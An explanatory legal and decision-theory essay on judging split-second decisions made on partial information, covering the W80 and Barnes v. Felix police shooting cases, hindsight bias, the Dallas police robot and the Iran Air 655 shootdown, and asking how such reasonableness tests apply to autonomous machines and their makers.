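# Judging fast machine decisions made on incomplete information: reasonableness standards for autonomous systems

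## What a reasonableness test asks, and what changes when a machine decides

A legal reasonableness test compares an act with what a reasonable person in the same position would have done, given what that person could have known at the time. Courts, juries and disciplinary panels apply such tests to drivers, doctors, company directors, police officers and soldiers. The hard cases involve people who acted quickly on partial information and turned out to be wrong. Software now makes some of these decisions itself, as when it brakes a car or places a trade. In other cases it supplies the belief on which a person acts, as when it marks a radar track as hostile. Judges developed the tests for people, and it takes care to work out which parts still apply to machines.

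### The parts of the test

On 11 December 2015 armed police in London closed in on a parked Audi. They had intelligence that the men inside had guns and planned to free two prisoners who were being taken to court. The windows had steamed up, so the officers could not see how many men were inside or what they were doing. An officer known as W80 opened the front passenger door and, by his own account, saw Jermaine Baker's hands move up towards a shoulder bag. W80 fired once and killed him. The bag held no gun, though there was an imitation one in the back of the car. Lords Lloyd-Jones and Stephens (2023) set out these facts in *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General*, in which the UK Supreme Court decided which test should apply to them.

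Whether W80 acted reasonably depends first on whose perspective we use. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American textbook on civil wrongs, contrasts an objective standard (what a reasonable person would have done or should have known) with a subjective one (what this defendant actually thought, knew or intended). The imagined reasonable person usually has the same job as the person being judged. Courts speak of a reasonable officer or a prudent director, and lawyers who study war speak of a reasonable commander.

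The imagined person also gets only ex ante information, which is what the actor knew or could have found out before the act. That includes the briefing about guns but not the fact that the bag was empty. American courts apply the same limit when they judge police use of force. Under Graham v. Connor (1989), they look at the circumstances known to the officer at that moment, as Donchig summarises the case in *Navigating the shift toward ‘generally accepted police practices’ in litigation*.

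Most people would make allowances for someone who has only a second to choose and can hardly weigh everything. But the disciplinary charge against W80 counted his speed against him, because he had fired almost immediately after opening the door.

That complaint only makes sense if he could have done something else, such as wait. The textbook advises looking for a precaution that the defendant could have taken and didn't. Often more than one option is reasonable. Donchig imagines a suspect, perhaps armed with a knife, who retreats into a garage. The police could call a tactical team, send in a dog, negotiate or hold the perimeter, and any of these may be reasonable. A critic therefore has to name an alternative and show that it was unreasonable not to choose it. There are also more alternatives the further back one looks. The police knew of the escape plot by 30 October, so whoever planned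 the operation had six weeks to consider options that W80 no longer had at the car door.

### Honest mistakes and reasonable ones

W80 made a mistake of fact, which is a false belief about the situation. English law splits self-defence into a trigger (what the person believed was happening) and a response (whether the force was reasonable given that belief). Criminal and civil law treat the trigger differently. In a criminal trial an honest belief is enough, even an unreasonable one, although the more unreasonable it is, the less likely a jury is to accept that anyone held it. In a civil claim a mistaken defendant can rely on the belief only if the mistake was reasonable.

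In Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police (2008), which Lloyd-Jones and Stephens quote at length, Lord Scott explained why criminal and civil law treat mistaken beliefs differently. Criminal law punishes, and as a rule nobody should be punished for an honest mistake. Civil law balances one person's rights against another's, and a victim should not lose the right not to be attacked because the attacker made a careless mistake. Both points seem right, and they concern separate issues.

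The choice of test decided what happened to W80. Prosecutors brought no charge. A public inquiry, applying the criminal test, found that he had killed Baker lawfully. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, accepted that his belief was honest but ordered a misconduct hearing because it considered the belief unreasonable. The Supreme Court held that the IOPC had used the right test.

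The government has since reversed that result. Godwin and Fulford (2025) argued in *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor* that the ruling had hurt the morale and recruitment of armed officers. From 30 June 2026, an honest belief is enough in misconduct cases too. The IOPC's *Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour* (2026) illustrates the change with the case of the officer who shot Chris Kaba in September 2022 and whom a jury acquitted of murder. He faced possible dismissal for conduct that could not lead to a hearing if he repeated it in September 2026. In August the IOPC (2026) confirmed that he would no longer face proceedings.

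### Conduct, proof and review

People who followed this change often misdescribed it. The Hertfordshire Police Federation, the officers' staff association, reported in *Change to use of force threshold welcomed by Fed branch* (2025) that the threshold would rise to "beyond reasonable doubt". The Justice Gap's *New rules for police use of force ‘undermine the rule of law’*, which reports on critics of the change, contains the same mistake. Both articles confuse a standard of conduct (how someone ought to behave) with a standard of proof (how sure the fact-finder must be about what happened).

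One IOPC question helps to separate them. For older cases, investigators ask whether "a reasonable disciplinary tribunal" could find, "on the balance of probabilities", that the force was unnecessary, unreasonable or disproportionate, given what the officer honestly and reasonably believed. The last part is the standard of conduct. The balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, is the standard of proof. The opening words set a standard of review, which is how closely one body re-examines a matter that is another's to decide. The investigator need not think the force was excessive, only that a reasonable tribunal could find it so. For newer cases, the question omits "and reasonably" but is otherwise the same. A panel that is 70% sure an officer never believed in the threat can therefore still find against him, whereas it would have to clear him if the standard of proof had been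 raised.

There is also a dispute about the standard of proof, but it concerns inquests. In 2020 the Supreme Court held, by three to two, that a coroner's court needs only proof on the balance of probabilities to conclude that a killing was unlawful. Godwin and Fulford treated that as a separate question.

Standards of review matter most where judges defer to whoever made the decision, and company law is the usual example. Eisenberg (1993), in *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review*, examined how and why the standard of conduct that courts state for directors differs from the standard of review they apply when judging them. Velasco, in *The role of aspiration in corporate fiduciary duties*, describes the standard of conduct as relatively demanding and the standard of review as more forgiving. A director who wins in court may therefore have met only the more forgiving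 standard.

### How sure is sure enough

The standard of proof concerns the judge's certainty. The actor's certainty is a different matter, and simple decision theory gives a benchmark for it. Suppose someone must either act against a possible threat or hold back, and let p be the probability that the threat is real. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and then does harm H_wrong. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, and then does harm H_miss. Acting has the lower expected harm when p × H_miss is greater than (1 − p) × H_wrong, which rearranges to:

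p > H_wrong / (H_wrong + H_miss)

Medicine uses the same rule. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer, who set the threshold for treating a patient at 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The formulas are identical if H_miss replaces B and H_wrong replaces H. Pauker and Kassirer meant the rule for when no further test is available. While there is still time to learn more, waiting is a third option, so it is premature to compare only the other two.

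Suppose a detector sounds an alarm for 95% of hostile objects and 1% of harmless ones, in a place where 1 object in 1,000 is hostile. Out of a million objects, the 1,000 hostile ones set off 950 alarms and the 999,000 harmless ones set off 9,990. Hostile objects therefore cause 950 of the 10,940 alarms, so p is about 8.7%. If wrongly attacking does 1 unit of harm and wrongly holding back does 4, the threshold for attacking is 1/5, or 20%. The alarm alone does not justify attacking, even though the detector is very accurate in the everyday sense.

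Suppose a second cue then appears that a hostile object is ten times as likely to show as a harmless one. The odds that the object is hostile were 950 to 9,990 after the alarm. They are now 9,500 to 9,990, which makes p about 49%, well over the threshold. This works only if the cue is independent of the alarm, so that a harmless object that set off the alarm is no more likely than any other harmless object to show the second cue. Two readings from the same faulty radar don't meet this condition, so the second adds less evidence than an independent cue would.

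Two people can agree on every figure for the detector and still disagree about whether the operator should have fired on the alarm alone. They may differ over the base rate, the share of objects that are hostile. If one of them thinks it was 1 in 100 that day, which is above the break-even point of about 1 in 380, the alarm alone gives a 49% chance that the object was hostile. Or they may agree on the base rate and differ over the harms. Someone who thinks a miss is more than about ten and a half times as bad as a wrongful attack will act at 8.7%, while someone who thinks the two equally bad needs 50% and would hold back even with both cues. Many arguments about whether an act was reasonable seem to be of this kind. In W80's case, the briefing served as a base rate. The officers had been told to expect guns, so a hand movement that would mean little at an ordinary traffic stop looked lethal.

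### Judging after the event

Negligence law has its own version of the threshold. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a defendant may be liable for skipping a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability P of the injury times the loss L. This is the same rule when the burden of the precaution is the same whether or not the accident happens. In that case, H_wrong is B and H_miss is L − B, so the threshold is B/L.

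Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can apply a reasonableness test once they know the outcome. They had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to half an hour of taped evidence about a city's drawbridge. Keeping an operator on through the winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The students were told that the precaution was therefore worth taking if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Some acted as a planning committee before any flood, and the rest acted as jurors after one. The jurors were told to estimate the probability as it stood when the city decided. Six of the 25 committee members (24%) would have hired the operator, while 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) held that the city should have.

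About half of the jurors also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to think of other ways the winter might have gone. The warning made no real difference. Of the 25 jurors who heard it, 14 found against the city, compared with 15 of the 26 who did not.

The sample was small. The students also decided alone and without instructions on the burden of proof, which Kamin and Rachlinski concede may have enlarged the gap. Still, the gap is wide, and Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises research that finds hindsight bias in judges too. Instructing jurors early may be a partial remedy, and Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, calls its effect promising.

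Ignoring the outcome altogether would be wrong. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that an outcome can be real evidence of how likely it was beforehand. A flood in a bridge's first winter is some reason to think that floods were never very rare there. If the committee was about right, the jurors erred by giving one flood far too much weight.

### What a machine changes

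If the detector also controlled the weapon, it could act autonomously, meaning that it could select and carry out an act without a human approving that particular act.

Where W80 had a belief, the detector has a computed score. There is little point in debating whether a score was honest, so the criminal test has no obvious application, but we can check whether the score was sound. A score is calibrated if, of all the cases scored at 30%, about 30% turn out to be real. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that developers of medical systems often train them on data in which the disease is far more common than it is in use. If the detector were trained that way, on equal numbers of hostile and harmless objects, it would score an alarm at 99% when the chance of a hostile object in the field was only 8.7%. Engineers can correct the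 score with Bayes' rule if they know the true base rate and if each kind of object looks the same in the field as it did in training. Without some such correction, the threshold rule gives no protection. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same warning about overconfident scores and points to an alternative, which is to design the system to abstain when it is unsure.

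The designers fixed the rule long before the event. This weakens the case for the usual allowance for haste, because even if the machine had only half a second, the people who chose its threshold had months and could have required a second cue. They are more like the planners of the Audi operation than the officer at the door. But they also had to guess at the conditions of use. As Flores and colleagues note, the relative harm of the two errors may differ in use from what was assumed in training. A threshold that was sensible when the designers set it can therefore be a poor one where someone else later applies it.

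A maker can also run the same rule in thousands of copies and predict the detector's error rate, whereas one officer's misjudgement is a single event. Suppose a wrongful attack counts as one unit of harm and a miss as four. Over a million objects, a fleet that fires on every alarm makes 9,990 wrongful attacks and misses 50 hostile objects, for 10,190 units of harm. Never firing would cause 4,000. If the second cue appears for 80% of hostile objects and 8% of harmless ones, a fleet that waits for both the alarm and the cue makes about 800 wrongful attacks and 240 misses, for roughly 1,760 units. A court that looks at only one wrongful attack does not see these totals, so it could as easily condemn the better rule as excuse the worse one.

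Finally, more than one actor could be judged. This also happens with human decisions. In the Ashley case, an officer fired the shot, but the defendant was the chief constable. When a machine decides, the actors are less closely connected, and the parts of the test give different results for each.

| Candidate | Decision in question | Time to decide | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | To act against this object | Often under a second | Hold back, wait for another cue, hand over to a person |
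| Its operator | To switch it on, trust it or override it | Seconds to hours | Override it, check another source |
| Its maker | Which data, sensors and threshold to use | Months or years | Add a sensor, raise the threshold, test for longer |
| The state that deploys it | To use it in this place, under these orders | Days to years | Choose another system, limit where and when it runs |

Judging the machine means comparing its act with a benchmark, usually a competent human, and any penalty falls on a person or an organisation. The operator, the maker and the state can be judged differently for the same shot. An operator who had ten seconds and a screen showing 99% may well have made a reasonable mistake. The maker, who knew that half the training examples were hostile, has a much weaker excuse. If the state had moved the detector from a battlefield to a civilian air route, its own officials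 had changed the base rate of hostile targets.

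## Police shootings and police robots: the test for split-second force

An American court hearing a civil claim over W80's shot would have asked whether the shot was reasonable for an officer in his position, regardless of his motives or whether his belief was honest. That test comes from Graham v. Connor, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1989.

Dethorne Graham, a diabetic in Charlotte, North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on and had a friend drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a queue and hurried out. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the friend's car. Other officers handcuffed Graham, ignored pleas to get him sugar and threw him headfirst into a police car. Nothing had happened at the shop, but Graham was left with a broken foot. The lower courts had asked, among other things, whether the officers acted "maliciously and sadistically".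 In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court told them to drop that question and apply the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. Bad motives do not make reasonable force unlawful, though a jury may treat signs of ill will as a reason to doubt the officer's story.

Judges applying Graham look at how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. They take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and allow for "split-second judgments" in tense, fast-changing situations. The rule against hindsight excludes facts learned later, whichever side they favor. FLETC's *Part II*, a training page for federal police, points out that a court should not hold it against Connor that nothing was amiss at the shop. Learning the next day that Graham had a violent record could not have helped Connor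 either.

### Two seconds or two minutes

Several federal appeals courts took the officer's viewpoint to mean his viewpoint at one instant. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), a case that began on a toll road outside Houston on 28 April 2016. Roberto Felix, a traffic officer, stopped Ashtian Barnes because the rental car he was driving had unpaid tolls. Barnes had no licence with him and rummaged through some papers. Felix told him several times to stop rummaging and said he smelled marijuana. Barnes opened the boot, where he thought he might have identification, and switched off the engine.

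*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fomby and Fomby, 2026), a later filing for Barnes's mother, reprints the trial judge's timeline of the dashcam video. At 2:45:43 Felix asked Barnes to get out, and the door opened. Five seconds later the tail lights came on. A second after that, Felix drew his gun and the car began to move. He jumped onto the doorsill, shouted twice at Barnes not to move and fired at 2:45:52, then again about a second later. His head was above the roof, so he could not see where he was aiming. Barnes managed to stop the car and died at the scene.

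His mother, Janice Barnes, sued. The trial judge and then the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, applied that circuit's "moment-of-threat" rule, under which courts consider only the danger at the moment that led the officer to shoot. They took that moment to be the two seconds Felix spent on the doorsill. A man clinging to a moving car can reasonably fear for his life, so Felix won. Judge Patrick Higginbotham, who wrote the Fifth Circuit's 2024 opinion, also wrote a separate opinion urging the Supreme Court to abolish the rule. He said he would have found the shooting unreasonable on all the facts.

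How far back a court looks determines which alternatives it can hold against an officer:

| Period before the first shot | What happened | What Felix could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | He clung to a moving car and could not see inside | Hold his fire, let go |
| 4 seconds | Barnes restarted the engine and the car moved off | Stand back and trace the number plate, give chase |
| About 2 minutes | Barnes had no licence, searched among papers, switched off the engine | Ask for the keys, wait for backup before ordering him out |

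In May 2025 all nine justices rejected the moment-of-threat rule. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the final moment will often matter most but that the inquiry "has no time limit", because earlier events affect how a reasonable officer would understand later ones. Those earlier events can help either side. In Plumhoff v. Rickard (2014), police shot at a driver whose car had nearly stopped. The Court found the shots justified partly because he had been fleeing for the previous five minutes, at times at over 100 miles an hour.

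Earlier events can also include the officer's own mistakes. Felix was in danger on the doorsill largely because he had jumped onto it. The justices left open whether such a mistake counts against an officer, since the lower courts had never considered it. Felix argued that an officer who has made a mistake does not lose the right to defend himself. That seems right as far as it goes, but it would let an officer rely on a danger that he had carelessly created. The appeals courts had disagreed about this before Barnes. The Sixth Circuit had held that deadly force may be excessive when an officer unreasonably puts himself in harm's way, while the Fourth Circuit had held that the officer's part in creating the danger was irrelevant. (A similar question arises in road crashes, when a driver brakes promptly but had approached too fast.)

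Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for himself and three other justices, stressed how poor an officer's options are when a driver pulls away. A chase can kill bystanders, and shots at the tyres can send the car into other people. The officer could let the driver go and trace the car later, which looks by far the safest course when the offence is unpaid tolls. Kavanaugh objected that the driver might be dangerous in the meantime, and that a known policy of letting drivers go would encourage more to flee.

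### Who decides, and with how much deference

The Supreme Court did not decide whether Felix had acted reasonably and sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit. In September 2025, Higginbotham, again writing for that court, found that Felix had acted reasonably. The court reasoned that Barnes might have started a high-speed chase in rush hour, that Felix knew almost nothing about him, and that none of the options was safe. The opinion relies heavily on Kavanaugh's concurrence.

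The Fifth Circuit also borrowed a sentence from Plumhoff, where the Supreme Court had said that the driver was intent on "resuming" his flight and would "again" pose a deadly threat to others on the road. The Fifth Circuit applied the sentence to Barnes but replaced those words with ellipses. They would not have fitted him, because he had been driving for only about three seconds when Felix fired. The police in Plumhoff had seen how the man drove when he fled, whereas the Fifth Circuit had to guess how Barnes would have driven.

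Fomby and Fomby argue that the ruling allows police to shoot any driver who tries to leave a traffic stop, and in February 2026 they asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again. They may overstate the ruling's reach, since the court that issued it also mentioned the traffic and the danger to Felix himself, although many traffic stops take place beside busy roads.

According to a footnote in the 2025 opinion, investigators found a loaded handgun under Barnes's seat. In 2024 Higginbotham had called Barnes "unarmed", in a line Howe quotes in *Supreme Court revives excessive force suit against officer*. Under Graham the discovery should make no difference, because Felix did not know about the gun when he fired.

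Felix won both times without a trial. A judge can grant summary judgment, which ends a case before it reaches a jury, when there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. The judge must read the evidence in favour of the side that would lose, which should have helped Janice Barnes. But qualified immunity protects an officer from paying damages unless he violated a constitutional right and earlier law had clearly established that his conduct was unlawful. Once he invokes it, the claimant must show both. An officer can use unreasonable force and still win if the law was unsettled at the time. The standard of conduct in Graham already allows for haste, and immunity adds something much like a forgiving standard of review. The Fifth Circuit did not need this extra protection to rule for Felix, because it found no constitutional violation.

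The court relied partly on Felix's testimony. He had sometimes said that he jumped because he feared the door would pin him, and sometimes that he wanted to stop Barnes from fleeing. When Barnes's parents questioned this account, the court replied that both reasons could be true and that the parents had offered no evidence for their doubts. Such evidence is hard to get because Barnes, the only other person at the car door, is dead.

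Later rulings have gone both ways. *8th Circuit again denies immunity in police clash* (Brown, 2026) reports on a Minneapolis officer accused of blinding a teenager with a chemical-filled projectile in 2020. The Supreme Court had vacated an earlier ruling against him in light of Barnes. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit again refused him immunity because the facts were in dispute, over a dissent that warned of a chilling effect on police decisions. So in both of these two cases, the same side won again on reconsideration. In December 2025 the Fifth Circuit (2025) also reversed a summary judgment for an officer who had shot a fleeing man, Estevan Ramirez, and sent the case back for further proceedings.

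Whether a jury hears such a case can matter as much as the test itself. The petition in *Green v. Tanner*, listed on SCOTUSblog, asked the Supreme Court whether a judge or a jury should decide if an officer's mistake of fact was reasonable. The Court declined to hear the case in January 2026.

### What a video can settle

In Scott v. Harris (2007), the Supreme Court treated a video as enough to settle such a dispute. Police had chased Victor Harris for nearly ten miles when an officer rammed his car off the road, leaving him paralysed. Harris said he had not put anyone at serious risk. The Court decided by eight votes to one that no reasonable jury could believe this after watching the video from the police cars, which it put online. *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* (Wanebo, 2018) notes that the Court also counted Harris's own fault against him, because he had chosen to flee and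 the people he might have hit had no part in that choice. A suspect's part in creating the danger therefore already counts, but the Court has not yet decided whether an officer's part counts too.

In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman tested the Court's confidence by showing the video to about 1,350 Americans. A majority agreed with the Court on the main points, but Black viewers, people on low incomes, residents of the Northeast, and those who called themselves liberals or Democrats were more likely to side with Harris. They tended to see less danger in his driving, blame the police more for the risk and find less justification for the ramming. The three thought the result in the case might be defensible. They objected to the claim that only one view of the video was reasonable, because the Court had relied on it to deny Harris a jury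 that might have included some of the dissenting viewers.

The viewers all watched the same chase but disagreed about how much risk the driving created and who was to blame for it, so a better camera would probably not have made them agree. In Barnes, the video left even some basic facts unclear. The trial judge could not tell whether Felix jumped before or after the car began to accelerate, which bears directly on whether he was escaping danger or putting himself in it. Courts in the Fifth Circuit nevertheless give extra weight to what a recording shows.

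### The Dallas robot

Felix had seconds to decide whether to shoot Barnes, but about ten weeks later police in Dallas had hours to decide how to deal with a gunman. On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a former Army reservist, opened fire on officers at a protest march and killed five of them. Wanebo reconstructs what followed from news reports. Within about a quarter of an hour, police had cornered Johnson in a hallway of a community college. He was behind a brick corner, and an officer would have had to cross some thirty feet in the open to reach him from the far end. The two sides negotiated and exchanged fire for more than four hours. Johnson taunted the police, asked how many he had killed and said he had planted bombs.

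At about half past midnight the police chief, David Brown, asked his staff for creative plans to end the standoff. Fifteen minutes later they gave him one, and he approved it on the way to meet the families of the dead. Officers fixed a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a remote-controlled bomb-disposal vehicle, drove it down the hallway and around the corner, and detonated the explosive just before half past one. The blast killed Johnson at once, the first time an American police force had killed by remote control.

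In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari distinguish three kinds of machine: those that a person steers throughout, those that a person only supervises, and those that receive a goal and work out the steps themselves. The Dallas vehicle was of the first kind and made no decisions itself. It was legally new because no officer was beside it, which makes it harder to apply a test built on the viewpoint of "a reasonable officer on the scene". The chief who authorised the bomb was not in the hallway, and the officers who drove the vehicle were out of Johnson's line of fire.

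Wanebo argues that Graham depends on the Court's stated assumption that police have to decide in a split second, and on an unstated one, that they are close to the suspect and can see him. An officer who suddenly faces a gun acts from adrenaline, fear, training and reflex, and judges cannot fairly hold her to an analysis that took them months. Police who send a machine have time to think, so Wanebo would have judges expect more of them. He proposes that courts also consider how long the officers had to decide, whether they had workable nonlethal options and thought about them, whether the situation was changing, and whether the suspect posed an imminent threat or was only in a position to pose one.

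Wanebo also complained that courts which looked only at the final instant treated a police sniper, hours into an unchanging standoff, like an officer surprised by a drawn gun. Barnes has since resolved much of that complaint, but it did not change another rule Wanebo criticises, that police need not choose the least forceful means available. Under Wanebo's test, a court would ask why police armed the Dallas vehicle with a bomb instead of tear gas or a stun grenade, if they had either available.

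The threshold rule from decision theory supports his general point. If failing to stop an attack is four times as bad as a wrongful killing when an officer faces the suspect, but only equally bad when a robot does, the chance of an attack needed to justify force rises from 20% to 50%. Distance therefore weakens the case for force, provided it removes people from danger.

Brown defended the Dallas bombing by saying that a conventional shot would have exposed officers to grave danger, and he feared that Johnson might charge "at a split second" and kill more of them. This is a strong defence, because nobody doubted that Johnson was willing to kill, and his shots at the approaching vehicle gave no sign that he would surrender. But the sudden decision Brown feared was Johnson's. Brown himself had time to ask for alternatives, and it was fair to expect him to use it. Wanebo, applying his own stricter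 test, calls the bombing reckless but concludes that it was reasonable.

### Limits on robotic force

Cities have hesitated to allow such robots. Isaacs and colleagues recount that police in San Francisco and Oakland both sought permission to use robots to apply force. San Francisco approved the proposal, then reversed itself in December 2022 after a public backlash. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced Taser-carrying drones as an answer to mass shootings and later paused their development. North Dakota, by contrast, passed a law that lets police arm drones with Tasers and pepper spray.

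The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on all robotic force against people, including threats and less-lethal weapons. Its reasons are that police oversight is weak, the law often shields officers from liability, and too little research exists on how armed robots affect people. It also reports the worry that officers may use force more readily against someone on a screen than against someone in front of them.

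The best argument against such a broad ban is that it includes less-lethal weapons. An officer operating a robot from a safe distance may be able to use pepper spray where an officer at the door would have drawn a gun, which would make the suspect safer too. Supporters of lethal robots usually have rarer emergencies in mind, such as an active shooter. A narrower rule might allow robots with less-lethal weapons but ban explosives and guns on them. But the harm from a cheap and apparently mild weapon depends on how often police would use it, which nobody knows. Wanebo's stricter test would not fully address this concern either, because courts would apply it only after someone had been hurt, and qualified immunity might end the claim before the test made any difference. The Policing Project therefore suggests that a task force consider removing immunity for reckless or negligent conduct with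 such robots.

### Fear and speed in a machine

The Graham allowance covers several things, and not all of them would apply to a robot that could choose to use force by itself.

The allowance for fear is the hardest to justify extending to machines. *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* (2026), a summary of Barnes in a psychiatry journal, cites research that links stronger stress reactions in officers to a greater risk of force. Courts tolerate some of the resulting errors because they cannot expect people to switch off their fear. A machine feels no fear, and the people who set its threshold for using force were not in danger when they set it.

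In the three seconds between Barnes's car moving and the first shot, a computer could have compared every option on Kavanaugh's list many times. It would still have had no information about who Barnes was or where he meant to go. A court could therefore reasonably excuse a machine's lack of information that no sensor could have supplied in time, but not its failure to evaluate an obvious alternative.

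Self-defence largely disappears as a justification when a robot takes the officer's place. If a robot had been on the doorsill instead of Felix, the danger on which the lower courts first relied would have been a danger to equipment. The only remaining argument for shooting Barnes would have been the risk he posed to other people, which was the most speculative part of the case. A department that sends a robot to a car door has in effect made holding back much less dangerous, and a court should expect the robot's rules to reflect that.

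The Graham test might not apply to some robot errors, because a Fourth Amendment seizure requires the government to stop someone by means it has intentionally applied. Wanebo quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's example of a parked police car that slips its brake and pins a passer-by to a wall, which is not a seizure even if the passer-by turns out to be a wanted murderer. A robot whose weapon fired because of a wiring fault would be a similar case. A robot that fired as designed, but at the wrong person, would be a harder case. The department intended it to use force on somebody, and a court could treat that intent as enough, as it might if an officer had shot the wrong man. Otherwise, the victim would probably have to sue for negligence, and the dispute would be about what the department and the manufacturer could have done before they sent the robot out.

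## Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns: air defence errors reconstructed from records

Air defence crews have worked for decades with machines that track aircraft and help decide which to shoot at. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Each crew wrongly believed it was under attack, and the authorities punished no one.

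### Seven minutes in the Gulf

The Vincennes's combat system, Aegis, linked the ship's radar, computers and missiles, and recorded the radar's measurements second by second. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the Aegis tapes with the crew's testimony. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. His superiors General George Crist of US Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own opinions.

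On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines. Iran Air 655 took off from there for Dubai at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. By Crist's count, the ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship's radar first detected the airliner. He had known of a possible air threat for about four of those minutes.

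| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Civilian code 6760 | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet, climbing, code 6760 only | Announced a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 feet, climbing | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
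| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 feet, climbing | Rogers held fire, as the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 15 | About 11,000 feet, climbing | An operator began to report falling altitude |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing | Fired two missiles |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor.

The report of an F-14 came from identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that queries an aircraft's transponder and gets a code in reply. The airliner replied 6760 throughout, in a mode that both civil and military aircraft use. But the ship's identification supervisor also saw the code 1100 in a purely military mode, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The area that the system queried did not move with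 the selected aircraft, so he was still querying the airfield. Fogarty thought that a military plane on the ground there could have answered, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The code may well have been genuine, but it belonged to another aircraft, and Aegis never attached it to the airliner's track.

The altitude error is harder to explain. According to Crowe, Rogers received correct figures until 10:23:45. Then the tactical information coordinator, who was already sure that the aircraft was an F-14, began to call out that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what he expects. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator or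 his listeners had swapped the figures for range and altitude. The design of the displays made such a slip easier. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. The small consoles showed the current altitude, which an operator had to compare with an earlier figure to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

Several of the crew clearly remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and the ship's report that day included the figure. The tapes show that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Without the tapes, investigators would have had several sincere witnesses saying that the airliner dived before it was hit, which it did not.

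The record also had gaps. Analysts could not extract data from the ship's display system, so they could not establish what Rogers and his senior advisers had called up on their consoles. They had no tapes from other ships and no flight recorder from the airliner. They relied largely on crew members' memories of what they had said to each other, and those memories had already proved unreliable about the altitude.

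### A wrong belief and a blameless captain

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, and Crist called the decision correct "given the facts which he had available to him". Both judged Rogers on what his team had told him, even though his ship's computer held the airliner's correct altitude all along. Rogers could have checked that altitude, so it was ex ante information too, and the inquiry needed a reason to leave it out. Crowe's reason was that nobody can double-check every report in a battle, and a captain fighting gunboats has to rely on the people he trained.

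This is persuasive for Rogers but much less so for his air-warfare adviser, whom the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names as Commander Lustig. Crist pointed out that a quick look at the console directly in front of him would have shown the altitude increasing. That was an alternative that cost a second or two. Crist sent him a letter of censure, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it, on the grounds that the officer was not culpable and that the publicity made a private letter impossible. The Secretary of Defense agreed. (Fogarty was himself on Crist's staff, so the command that ran the operation also investigated it.)

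The three officers disagreed about whether Rogers would still have fired if one thing had been different. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer. Crist thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it mattered. He thought that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy and the crew would probably have done the same. No tape can settle the disagreement, because it depends on what Rogers would have thought.

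If Crowe is right, the crew's mistakes made little difference, and the blame shifts to the presumption that an unidentified aircraft was hostile. He wrote that Rogers could suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise". Yet most of the accurate evidence against it would have fitted an airliner almost as well. The aircraft came from an airport that airlines used. It flew straight towards the ship, but the ship had manoeuvred to within a mile of the centreline of the airway to Dubai. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off that centreline, but the airway was 20 miles wide and the ship's screen showed it as a single line.

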